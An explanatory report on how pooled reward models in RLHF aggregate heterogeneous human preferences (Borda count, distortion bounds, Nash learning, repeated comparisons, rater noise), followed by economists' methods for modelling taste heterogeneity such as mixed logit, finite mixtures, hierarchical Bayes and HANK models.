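A Bradley–Terry model requires the odds that answer 1 beats answer 2 to equal the odds that 1 beats 3 multiplied by the odds that 3 beats 2. Averaging over people breaks this rule. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people.

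| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the whole population, answer 1 beats answer 3 with odds of 1.35, and answer 3 beats answer 2 with odds of 0.92. A single Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict that answer 1 beats answer 2 with odds of about 1.25, or 55.5 per cent of the time. But answer 1 wins 49.8 per cent of the time, so no single set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

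Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparison data fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly when each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one answer beating another are the ratio of their numbers. Engineers can guarantee this by drawing the winning answers from a "good" source and the losing ones, independently, from a "bad" source. If the condition fails, the fitting procedure finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The pooled reward then depends on which answers people saw as well as what they thought of them.

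### The pooled reward and the Borda count

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, even when no set of rewards fits the comparisons perfectly. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a user prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward function flexible enough to give every answer any reward.

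The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to one answer's reward can't improve the fit any further. For the Bradley–Terry model, this means that each answer's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), and the alternatives are the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

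For one person who follows a Bradley–Terry model, the Borda count ranks answers in the same order as that person's rewards. For a group, the ranking may differ from the order of average rewards, because the Borda count measures how often an answer wins, and even a very strong preference can't add more than one win per comparison.

### Medium-length summaries

Shirali and colleagues show the consequences with an example in which one third of people (type A) strongly prefer long summaries, one third (type B) strongly prefer short ones, and one third (type C) slightly prefer medium ones.

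| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

When people compare medium with short, types A and C each choose medium 73.1 per cent of the time and type B chooses it 4.7 per cent of the time, for an average of (73.1 + 4.7 + 73.1) / 3 = 50.3 per cent. Medium also beats long 50.3 per cent of the time, because A's and B's percentages are swapped. Short and long each win half of their comparisons with each other. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count and the pooled reward ranks it first, although it has the lowest average reward.

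This happens because the logistic function flattens out as differences grow. Type B prefers short to medium by 3, while types A and C each prefer medium to short by 1. A difference of 1 moves a person's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split, and a difference of 3 moves them only 45 points. A preference three times as strong therefore counts only about twice as much, so the two weak preferences for medium narrowly outweigh the one strong preference for short.

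An engineer who checked the model's fit would find nothing wrong because, unlike in the previous example, a single Bradley–Terry model fits these win rates exactly. Medium's reward is only 0.013 higher than the others, but the third step of training can magnify this gap. With τ = 0.01, the ratio of medium to short summaries becomes 3.6 times what it was before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace several people's judgements of a pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. With enough judges, this would raise medium's win rate from 50.3 per cent to a clear majority.

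Choosing medium is a mistake if the goal is the highest average reward, but that goal is open to argument. Medium summaries give everybody a reward of 1, while short ones give two thirds of people nothing. If we multiplied the three types' rewards instead of adding them, medium would score 1 and short would score 0. Shirali and colleagues reply that we can't base such a rule on comparisons, because they reveal each person's rewards only up to an added constant. If we add 10 to all of A's and C's rewards, none of their choices change, but the product for short becomes 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 and the product for medium becomes 11 × 1 × 11 = 121, so short now wins. They prove, under weak conditions, that only weighted sums avoid this problem, and they regard equal weights as the natural choice.

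Summing rewards still requires a comparison between people, and the Bradley–Terry model makes this comparison implicitly. It measures the strength of a preference by how consistently someone chooses. If A chooses more consistently than C only because A reads the summaries more carefully, A's estimated rewards will be larger and A will count for more in the average, even if they care equally.

If we accept that comparison, the loss from pooling can be arbitrarily large. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider a population in which 70 per cent of people prefer one answer by 1 unit of reward and the rest prefer the other by much more. If the minority's preference is 10 units, the first answer's average reward is 2.3 lower than the second's, but people still choose it 51 per cent of the time. Making the minority's preference stronger increases the loss but hardly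 changes the percentage.

### How the alternatives affect the ranking

The Borda count also depends on how often people see each alternative. In the example with three answers, answer 2 has the highest average reward. Suppose that answer 3 makes up 2 per cent of the answers in the comparisons and that answers 1 and 2 make up equal shares of the rest. The pooled reward then ranks answer 2 first. If the share of answer 3 rises to 4 per cent, the pooled reward ranks answer 1 first, because answer 1 beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does. The ranking changes even though nobody's preferences have, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't correct it.

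A language model can easily cause such a shift by paraphrasing itself. If it writes answer 3 in several slightly different ways, answer 3 will appear more often in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy: near-copies share their weight, so ten versions of an answer count for little more than a single version. The engineer still has to decide which answers are similar enough to treat as copies.

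Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test how easily rankings change. They estimated each reply's reward for Republicans, Democrats and others, then varied how often each reply was sampled as the alternative to another. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20 per cent) and the top reply for 136. For half of the 306, shifting 23 per cent of the sampling probability between replies was enough to change the ranking.

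One survey question asked people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda count put the third of the four replies first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". This shows that real disagreements can lead the two methods to pick different replies, but it is weak evidence about how often chatbots go wrong, because respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing a reply that everyone would receive.

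In practice, a reward function also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so the reward for each answer can't be set independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, the fitted function may rank one answer above another even though everyone prefers the other. This can happen because the same weights apply to every comparison, and the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

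### What one comparison per person can't reveal

If the comparisons are anonymous, so that we can't tell which ones came from the same person, no method can recover the average reward from them in general.

Suppose a quarter of people prefer long answers to short ones by 4 units of reward, and three quarters prefer short to long by 0.67. The first group chooses long 98 per cent of the time and the second group chooses it 34 per cent of the time, so overall people choose long half the time. Long has the higher average reward, by 0.5. If these preferences are reversed, people still choose each answer half the time, but short has the higher average reward. The two populations produce identical data, so no method can determine from that data alone which answer has the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises with any continuous model of how people choose,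 if there are at least two types of people and two answers.

Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people's differences from the average are symmetrical, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, somebody else likes it less by the same amount. The answer that wins more than half of the comparisons then has the higher average reward. Their "sign estimator" therefore chooses the rewards that predict the most choices correctly, instead of the rewards that make the choices most likely. When they tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without imposing symmetry, it disagreed with the population's true average preferences in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for the usual method.

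However, the summary example isn't symmetrical, and the sign estimator would choose medium too. Anonymous comparisons also can't show that a population is symmetrical. The two populations with opposite preferences look the same as one where everyone is indifferent.

### Distortion

Since some error is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues ask how large it can be. They define the distortion of a training method as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in every population, the method's policy achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

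In their model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the person chooses y over y′ with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(y′))). The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility and is unrelated to discounting. With β = 5, a person chooses the answer with the higher utility 99 per cent of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and 62 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.1.

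If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. At β = 5 this is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or about 2.53.

The proof uses a case with one good answer among many poor ones. Suppose 2.47 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group nearly always chooses the special answer, and the second chooses against it 51.2 per cent of the time, so it wins exactly half of its comparisons. Every other pair of answers also splits evenly. A training method therefore cannot identify the special answer from the comparisons and will almost certainly miss it. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the average of 0.0098 for each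 of the others.

The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, rising from 1.08 at β = 1 to 5.0 at β = 10. We infer how strong a preference is from how consistently people choose, so if someone always picks the better answer, even when it is only slightly better, we can't tell their strong preferences from their weak ones.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes an alternative to RLHF that doesn't use a reward function. It fits a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one answer to another and doesn't require a single ranking. The language model then plays a game against a rival, in which each produces an answer and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The aim of training is to find a Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any rival.

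If the population's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, the equilibrium is a mix of several answers rather than one arbitrary choice. In the earlier cycle between x, y and z, each answer would appear a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has the lowest possible distortion. The table shows the worst cases at β = 5.

| Method | Free to choose any answer | Limited to policies near the starting model |
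|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least 2.53 | at least 2.53 |
| RLHF or DPO | more than 2.53, at most 6.42 | can exceed 7 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | at most 2.53 | at most 2.53 |

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper limit from 6.42 to 5.07 when voters rank all the candidates, which means every pair is compared equally often.

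RLHF can do much worse when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example, 97.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from answer c, 0.2 from a and nothing from b. The others get 1 from b and nothing from a or c. Against c, b wins 3.1 per cent of the time and a wins 3.0 per cent, because b's few supporters prefer it so strongly. So if c makes up 99.5 per cent of the answers in the comparisons, b gets a higher reward than a. Suppose the starting model almost never writes c, and the penalty for moving away from that model stops it from learning to. Training will then push it towards b, which has an average utility of 0.025, when it could have written a, which has nearly 8 times as much (0.195). This ratio grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit if engineers choose the pairs for comparison in certain uneven ways.

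Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares a and b directly. But its guarantee concerns the worst case, and it doesn't always give better results than RLHF. In the summary example, medium beats both other lengths, so the equilibrium is to write only medium summaries, the same result as under the Borda count. The guarantee also covers only the average over all users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend to smaller groups, who may do much worse.

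### Asking the same person again

Asking a user the same question repeatedly can provide information that asking once does not. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each user must compare the same two language models on the same task for a website to rank models by their average utility to users. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, the number of repeats needed is proportional to log(1/Δ), and no method can do better. If the gap is half as large, each user therefore needs only a fixed number of extra repeats. If the website made the most obvious estimate of each user's utilities and averaged the results, the number of repeats could grow with 1/Δ², so a gap half as large could require four times as many.

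One of their ideas is to look at streaks. Suppose somebody chooses A over B the first time. We score this as 1, add ½ if they choose A again, add ⅓ if they choose it a third time, and stop when they change their mind. A streak for B gets a negative score. If p is the chance that the person chooses A, the average score after d comparisons is the sum of the first d terms of

(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

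The full series adds up to log(p / (1 − p)), which under the Bradley–Terry model is exactly the difference between the two rewards.

In the choice between medium and short summaries, after one comparison per person, a preference of 1 has an average score of 0.46 and a preference of 3 has 0.91. The two weak preferences for medium add up to 0.92, so medium is narrowly ahead. After three comparisons, the scores are 0.82 and 1.65. The weak preferences now add up to 1.63, before rounding, so short is narrowly ahead, as it should be. With enough people, three comparisons each will correct the ranking in this example.

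Aiyer and Shao also describe a version that stops at random and gives later comparisons more weight to compensate. It needs only a constant number of comparisons per person on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one of their simulations.

Real data fall short of what these methods need. By January 2024, the website Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all their prompts. The theory also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, like tosses of the same biased coin. But someone who sees the same two answers again may remember their choice and repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong.

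### The case for pooling

A company that has only anonymous comparisons can't fit a separate reward for each person, and may not be able to recognise different types of user later. If it needs one policy for everyone, a pooled reward is simple to compute and often good enough. Shirali and colleagues trained a version of the language model Llama 3 on the preferences of simulated people, some of whom liked long conversations, some medium and some short. Although these preferences conflict by design, the pooled reward model agreed with the average reward in 89.6 per cent of test cases, compared with only 67.4 per cent for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

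Sometimes we want a single standard. Liu and colleagues illustrate RLHF with a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa. A user who once preferred the wrong name should still be given the right one. Shirali and colleagues accept that a widely shared idea of truth or safety may matter more than individual tastes. This supports using a single policy, but it doesn't show that averaging people's choices is the right way to find one. If most raters believed that Zuma was still president, a pooled reward would be higher for the wrong answer.

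The Borda count also has an advantage over the average reward, because it tends to select answers that most people find acceptable and avoid answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that this favours blandness. Blandness may be a reasonable trade-off in a customer service chatbot.

### Do raters' choices express preferences?

Another defence of pooling is that much of the disagreement between raters doesn't reflect different preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split between two answers has at least three possible explanations. Half the population may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, everyone may choose differently from one occasion to the next, or nobody may have a preference but the form forced them to pick. Anonymous choices look the same in all three cases, but each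 calls for a different response. A developer might serve the two halves separately in the first case, average out the noise in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

Asking the same raters to repeat a comparison also helps distinguish a population with firm but evenly split preferences from one choosing at random. In both cases, two different people disagree half the time, but only people choosing at random also disagree with their own earlier answers, and they do so just as often. Letting raters answer "no preference" identifies those who are indifferent.

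In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such inconsistencies in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rated the harmfulness of prompts. Both used scales that run up to 100. When the same person rated two nearly identical items in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases. In PluriHarms, where the items were less alike, the figure was 36 per cent. One person rated three friendly chatbot replies to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words.

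*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study of only ten people, who repeated their comparisons after three days. They often failed to prefer the same answer again when they had originally called it only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on answers that people had called "much better".

These findings support treating some disagreement as noise, but they don't show that pooling removes it. Averaging over more people wouldn't cancel out errors that lean in one direction, and in PluriHarms, people who rated inconsistently gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

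It isn't clear that leaving out inconsistent raters is right either. Some may be careless, while others may hold a more permissive view of harm and apply it unevenly. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' age, politics and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, which makes it hard to screen people in advance. They haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They accept that the usual assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better than the other, as when a user asks for the name of a president.

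Checking every judgement twice would be expensive, but a developer could have the same raters repeat a small sample of comparisons with a "no preference" option. That would give a rough idea of how much disagreement would remain if everybody had time to think, and therefore how much a single reward function leaves out.

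## How economists model people with different utility functions

One reward function fitted to many people's choices can fit the data well and still leave out much of what they disagree about. Economists faced this problem long before language models existed. They often estimate one set of preference parameters for a whole dataset, as if a single person had made all the choices, but they have also developed several ways to let the parameters vary from person to person.

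### What a pooled estimate gets wrong

Economists use experiments to study how people learn when they play the same game many times. One theory, called reinforcement learning, is that players repeat whatever has worked for them before. Another, belief learning, is that they predict an opponent's next move from earlier ones and choose the best reply. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, shows that fitting one set of parameters to players who differ can severely bias the results in favour of reinforcement learning.

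Suppose half the players choose left 80 per cent of the time, the other half choose it 20 per cent of the time, and nobody learns. A player who has just chosen left probably prefers left, so the next choice is left 68 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent after a choice of right. If every choice earns some money, a researcher who assumes that the players are all alike will conclude that earning money from left makes people choose it again. Reinforcement theory appears to explain the behaviour because it predicts from players' own past choices, which reveal what kind of players they are. Belief learning predicts from the opponents' choices, which contain much less of this information.

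Wilcox found the bias both when researchers compare how well the two theories fit and when they estimate each theory's importance in a combined model. Letting the parameters vary between players greatly reduced the bias, even when the researcher assumed the wrong pattern of variation. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) list this finding and lack of space among their reasons for saying little about attempts to fit learning theories to experimental data.

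A pooled estimate may also fail in new situations. According to *Homogeneity Bias*, a single parameter can match the combined behaviour of different players in a simple game with two actions, but we shouldn't expect the same value to work in another game. In *Representative agent and participant-specific models*, a guide to estimating models from experiments, Bland mostly avoids pooled models for these reasons, but he still fits one first to find mistakes in the code quickly.

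### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known example of what goes wrong concerns commuters. The Bradley–Terry model covers choices between two options, and the logit model extends it to any number:

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + …)

Here Vᵢ is the utility of option i, apart from a random error, and everyone has the same V. Suppose half the commuters in a town drive and half take a red bus, so the car and the bus must have the same V. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour, and nobody cares about colour. All three options now have the same V, so the model predicts that each will get a third of the commuters, which means that a third of the drivers would switch to a bus even though the new bus offers them nothing the old one didn't.

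The mistake comes from a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the logit formula, the ratio between the car's share and the red bus's share depends only on their own utilities, so a new option takes customers from both in proportion to their shares. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) traces criticism of this property back at least to Gérard Debreu in 1960.

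Suppose that half the commuters are car-lovers and half are bus-lovers, and that each group follows its own logit model. The table shows the predicted shares, in per cent, once the blue bus is introduced. The strength of preference is the difference in utility between a person's favourite form of transport and the other.

| Strength of preference | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one taste for all) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
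| 2 | 42.5 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| No limit | 50 | 25 | 25 |

With strong preferences, we get the sensible answer that the car has half the passengers and each bus has a quarter, because nearly all the blue bus's passengers come from the red bus. The car and the red bus had equal shares in every row before the blue bus arrived, so an economist who saw only those shares could not have told which row was right.

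Even the last row doesn't prove that tastes differ, because we would see the same shares if every commuter had an even chance each morning of preferring to drive. We need repeated choices by the same person to distinguish the two cases, as we do with people who rate chatbot answers.

### Letting tastes vary continuously

Most people are neither pure car-lovers nor pure bus-lovers. In mixed logit, also called random-coefficient logit, each option has a list of attributes xᵢ, such as price and speed, and each person has a list of weights α for how much they care about each one. The chance that a person picked at random from the population chooses option i is

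P(i) = ∫ [ e^(α·xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(α·xⱼ) ] G(dα)

The expression in square brackets is the ordinary logit formula for a person with weights α, where α·xᵢ is the sum of the attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The integral averages this formula over the population, whose weights have distribution G. If everyone has the same weights, the model reduces to ordinary logit. Researchers usually assume a shape for G, such as a bell curve, and estimate its mean and spread. The integral rarely has an exact solution, so a computer approximates it by drawing many sets of weights from G and averaging the choice probabilities they produce.

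In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) proved that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can match all the choice probabilities of any random utility model to within any margin of error. In random utility models, each person chooses the option with the highest utility, but the researcher can't observe everything that affects it. Roughly, the conditions are that utility changes continuously with the attributes of the options and the characteristics of the people, and that ties have zero probability. The proof replaces the true utility with a polynomial in the observed variables, whose coefficients vary between people, and adds a logit error too small to matter.

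The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but doesn't show how to find it or how many terms the polynomial needs. A good approximation also doesn't have to describe how anyone thinks. McFadden and Train say that we can read the varying weights as differences in taste, or treat the whole formula as a flexible way of fitting choice probabilities.

### Who buys a BMW?

According to a textbook by Kenneth Train, the first applications of mixed logit were apparently two studies of car demand in 1980. The most influential application is a 1995 paper by Berry and colleagues. They imagine that the Yugo, a very cheap car, and the Mercedes have the same market share. Ordinary logit then implies that if the price of a BMW rises, equal numbers of its customers will switch to each, although most people about to buy a BMW would never consider a Yugo.

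They had prices, attributes and total sales for nearly every car model sold in the United States over 20 years, but no data on who bought which car. For each guess about how widely tastes vary, they simulated buyers with different incomes and tastes, and calculated the average appeal each car would need to sell as well as it did. They then looked for the spread of tastes that best fit the results. They also had to allow for qualities missing from the data, such as style. These make a car both more expensive and more popular, so an estimate that ignores them makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

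The estimates are much more plausible than those of ordinary logit. A $1,000 rise in the price of a Mazda 323, a small cheap car, increases the market share of the similar Nissan Sentra by 0.7 per cent and has almost no effect on a BMW's share. The BMW's closest substitute is the Lexus. Ordinary logit also implies that about 90 per cent of the people who give up on any given car will buy no new car, while the model with varied tastes gives much lower figures.

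An average can hide large differences in taste. Berry and colleagues couldn't distinguish the average taste for fuel economy from zero, but tastes varied widely among buyers. A 10 per cent improvement in fuel economy would raise sales of the three small cars in their sample table by about 10 per cent and slightly reduce sales of the least fuel-efficient cars. Some of this variation may not be a matter of taste in Stigler and Becker's sense, since someone with four children needs a bigger car than someone who lives alone. Berry and colleagues mention household size and region as characteristics that researchers could add to the model.

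The model also did well on a test outside the usual range of the data. It predicted almost exactly the average fuel economy of new cars in 1974 and 1975, after the 1973 oil price rise. Its predictions got worse from 1976, when manufacturers introduced new small cars, because it took the range of cars on sale as given.

Market totals give only weak evidence about how tastes vary. Berry and colleagues had much more trouble separating the average taste from the spread of tastes when they used a single year of data, because changes in the products on offer show who switches to what. *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data* (2004), by the same three economists, uses a survey in which people who had just bought a car named their second choice. If most BMW buyers name a Lexus, we learn directly that the two cars appeal to the same people.

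### When the attributes are too few

The theorem shows that a model with varying tastes can describe any pattern of substitution, provided it includes enough attributes or enough combinations of them. Researchers tend to assume that any such model is this flexible, but many use too few attributes or combinations for the theorem to apply.

Suppose we describe three cars only by their size, which is 1, 2 or 3, and a constant for each car's general quality. Somebody who puts a weight of α on size gets a utility of 2α plus a constant from the medium car. The average of their utilities from the small and large cars is also 2α plus a constant. The α cancels when we compare the two, so the medium car is either better than that average for everybody or worse for everybody. If it is better, nobody can rank it last, and if it is worse, nobody can rank it first. Apart from random errors, the model can't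 represent a town where some people rank the medium car first and others rank it last, however widely α varies.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) gives the general condition for a fixed list of options. A model of this kind can approximate every possible mixture of rankings only if we can't write any option's attributes as a combination of the others' with weights that add up to 1. The number of attributes must therefore be at least the number of options minus one. The car study used a handful of attributes for about a hundred car models a year, which is far too few to meet this condition. It could still get the main patterns right, because real buyers don't have every conceivable ranking.

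The 2026 version of the paper gives an example using data on DVD sales, with four options and two attributes. The model can't produce half of the 24 possible rankings, and it can never predict that many buyers would switch between options 1 and 3, or between options 2 and 4. Suppose option 4 is to buy nothing, product 3 earns the shop the most per sale, and the shop has to drop either product 1 or product 2. A quarter of customers like product 1 best and would buy product 3 if it were dropped, while another quarter like product 2 best and would leave without it. The shop should drop product 1, but the model can't predict either reaction and may lead the shop to drop product 2 and lose a quarter of its customers.

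### A few types of people

A finite mixture model assumes that the population consists of a small number of types, each with its own utility function. It is a mixed logit in which G has only a few possible values, and researchers also call it a latent class model, because nobody observes the types directly. If type k makes up a share sₖ of the population, the probability of one person's whole sequence of choices is

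s₁ × P(choices | type 1) + s₂ × P(choices | type 2) + …

The computer starts with a guess about the types and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type. It then re-estimates each type's tastes, weighting each person by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. The method that produced the three types of social preferences in Switzerland instead assigned each person to a single group.

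Suppose there are equally many car-lovers, who drive on 90 per cent of days, and bus-lovers, who drive on 10 per cent. Someone we see drive once has a 90 per cent chance of being a car-lover, and someone we see drive on three days out of four has an almost 99 per cent chance. But we can't tell from one day of data on each commuter that there are two types, because half of them would also drive if everyone were alike and drove on half of days. With two days of data, 82 per cent of people will make the same choice twice if there are two types, compared with 50 per cent if everyone is alike. To estimate a finite mixture, economists therefore need repeated choices by the same people, or choices from several different sets of options, and it helps if the types are far apart.

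The researcher has to choose the number of types. Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007), in *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions of Random Coefficients*, make it computationally easy to include many. If the researcher lists possible types in advance and estimates only their shares, each choice probability is a sum of known numbers weighted by those shares. An ordinary linear regression can estimate the shares, as long as it doesn't allow negative ones. The method can approximate any distribution of tastes if it includes enough types. Results are easier to interpret with few types, but the researcher may then mistake a smooth range of tastes for two or three kinds of people.

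### Borrowing information from the group

If we have many choices from each person, we could estimate each person's utility function separately. Bland tries this with an experiment in which 174 people each made 78 choices about dividing money with somebody else. He uses the same formula as the Swiss study, where *a* measures how much a person minds being behind. For the first participant, the most plausible values of *a* run from −0.26 to 0.51, so after 78 choices we still can't tell whether this person dislikes it when the other person has more or is pleased for them.

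Hierarchical Bayesian estimation, which Richard used on the gambles in Moldova, is a compromise between one estimate for everyone and a separate estimate for each person. In the simplest case, where people's parameters and the errors in measuring them both follow bell curves, the estimate for one person is

w × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the group average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

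Here τ is the standard deviation of the true parameter across people, and s is the uncertainty in the estimate from one person's choices. Suppose the parameter averages 0.3, τ is 0.2, and one person's choices suggest a value of 0.7.

- If s is 0.2, then w is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.50.
- With four times as many choices, s falls to 0.1, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate is 0.62.
- With a quarter as many, s is 0.4, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.38.

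The less we know about someone, the more we assume they resemble everyone else. This usually improves predictions, because when someone looks extreme after a few choices, errors in those choices have probably exaggerated how unusual they are.

The method estimates τ from the same data. The separate estimates vary partly because people differ and partly because of errors, so their variance should be about τ² + s². If s is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.28, their variance is about 0.08. Errors account for half of that, and τ is 0.2. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, errors account for all the variance, so the method estimates τ as zero and gives everyone the group average. This is again a shared utility function, but the method has inferred it from the data, whereas a pooled estimate assumes it from the start.

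Hierarchical models need fewer choices per person than separate estimates do, but they need a fair number of people, since three or four are too few to estimate how much a population varies. They can also be inaccurate for unusual people. If nine tenths of a group have a value near 0.2 and the rest have a value near 1, a single bell curve will pull the estimates for the minority towards the majority's value. Researchers can reduce the problem by combining the two methods, with a separate bell curve for each type.

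### Economies with many households

Macroeconomists can't observe 78 choices by each household in a country. Gorman's conditions for a representative household rarely hold, so many now simulate a large population instead. They write down the Bellman equation for one household, solve it for every combination of wealth and income, and then simulate thousands of households with different runs of good and bad luck.

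In most of these models, everyone has the same utility function and discount factor. Households can't insure against losing income and can borrow only a limited amount, so luck gradually makes some rich and others poor. Economists call these households heterogeneous, but in this report's terms they have identical own-payoff utility and different circumstances, which is consistent with Stigler and Becker's approach.

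Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, used such a model to study how a cut in interest rates makes people spend more. (HANK stands for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian", and in New Keynesian models prices adjust slowly.) Every household has logarithmic utility and discounts the future at 5.1 per cent a year. Each can hold money in an account that pays little, or in a better investment that costs something to sell. A household may therefore own a lot and still have no cash to spare, as is the case for about two thirds of the model's hand-to-mouth households. On average, households spend 16 per cent of an unexpected $500 within three months, which is within the range of estimates from American tax rebates.

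An interest rate cut raises consumption directly, because saving earns less and people would rather spend now. It also raises consumption indirectly, mainly because the extra spending leads firms to hire more workers, who then spend their wages. In a model with a representative household, nearly the whole increase is direct. In the model of Kaplan and colleagues, only about 20 per cent is direct, because a household with no cash doesn't respond to a slightly lower return on savings but spends most of a pay rise. The total increase is also almost 50 per cent larger than with a representative household, though its size depends on what the government does with the interest it saves on its debt.

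Later work has made the contrast less stark. Debortoli and Galí (2025) find that a representative household approximates the totals in a HANK model well as long as no household reaches its borrowing limit. Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2026), in *Understanding the Macroeconomic Implications of Heterogeneity*, add that in the simplest HANK models, the overall effect of monetary policy can be much the same as with a representative household, even though the policy affects households through different channels.

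A representative household is a far worse model of how people spend when a government hands out money. Lottery winners in Norway spend about half of their prize in the first year and noticeably more than usual for several years afterwards. Auclert and colleagues compare three models with this evidence. A representative household would spread the money over its lifetime and spend about 5 per cent in the first year. A mixture of savers and people who spend everything at once can match the first year, but not the next few. A model with many households, a limit on borrowing and the two kinds of account comes close to matching spending in all of these years. This implies that government payments during a recession keep raising demand, and perhaps inflation, for years.

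Age is another circumstance in which households in these models can differ. *HANK Comes of Age* (Bardóczy, Savoia and Velásquez-Giraldo, 2024) adds life stages, so that the young tend to have little wealth and to spend more of any extra income.

### When households differ in patience

Models in which people differ only in their luck often produce nobody as rich as the richest people in real life. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith showed this in 1998, using a model with one kind of asset, where the main risk was unemployment. The model's Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has equal wealth and close to 1 if one person owns everything, was only 0.25, compared with 0.79 in American data. The richest 1 per cent owned 3 per cent of the wealth in the model and 30 per cent in the data.

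Krusell and Smith then gave each household one of three quarterly discount factors, 0.9858, 0.9894 or 0.9930. Most households had the middle one, and a household's discount factor changed about once in a generation. The Gini coefficient for wealth rose to 0.82, and the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth rose to 24 per cent. Small differences in the discount factor compound over time, so the most patient households give a reward 50 years away more than four times as much weight as the least patient do. The most patient households keep saving at interest rates that lead others to run down their wealth, and so end up owning most of the wealth.

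Even so, average wealth was almost enough to predict wages and interest rates in both versions. The people who own most of the wealth respond to a small increase in it in nearly the same way, so how it is divided among them hardly affects the predictions. Differences in patience can therefore be necessary to explain the distribution of wealth but unnecessary for predicting some totals.

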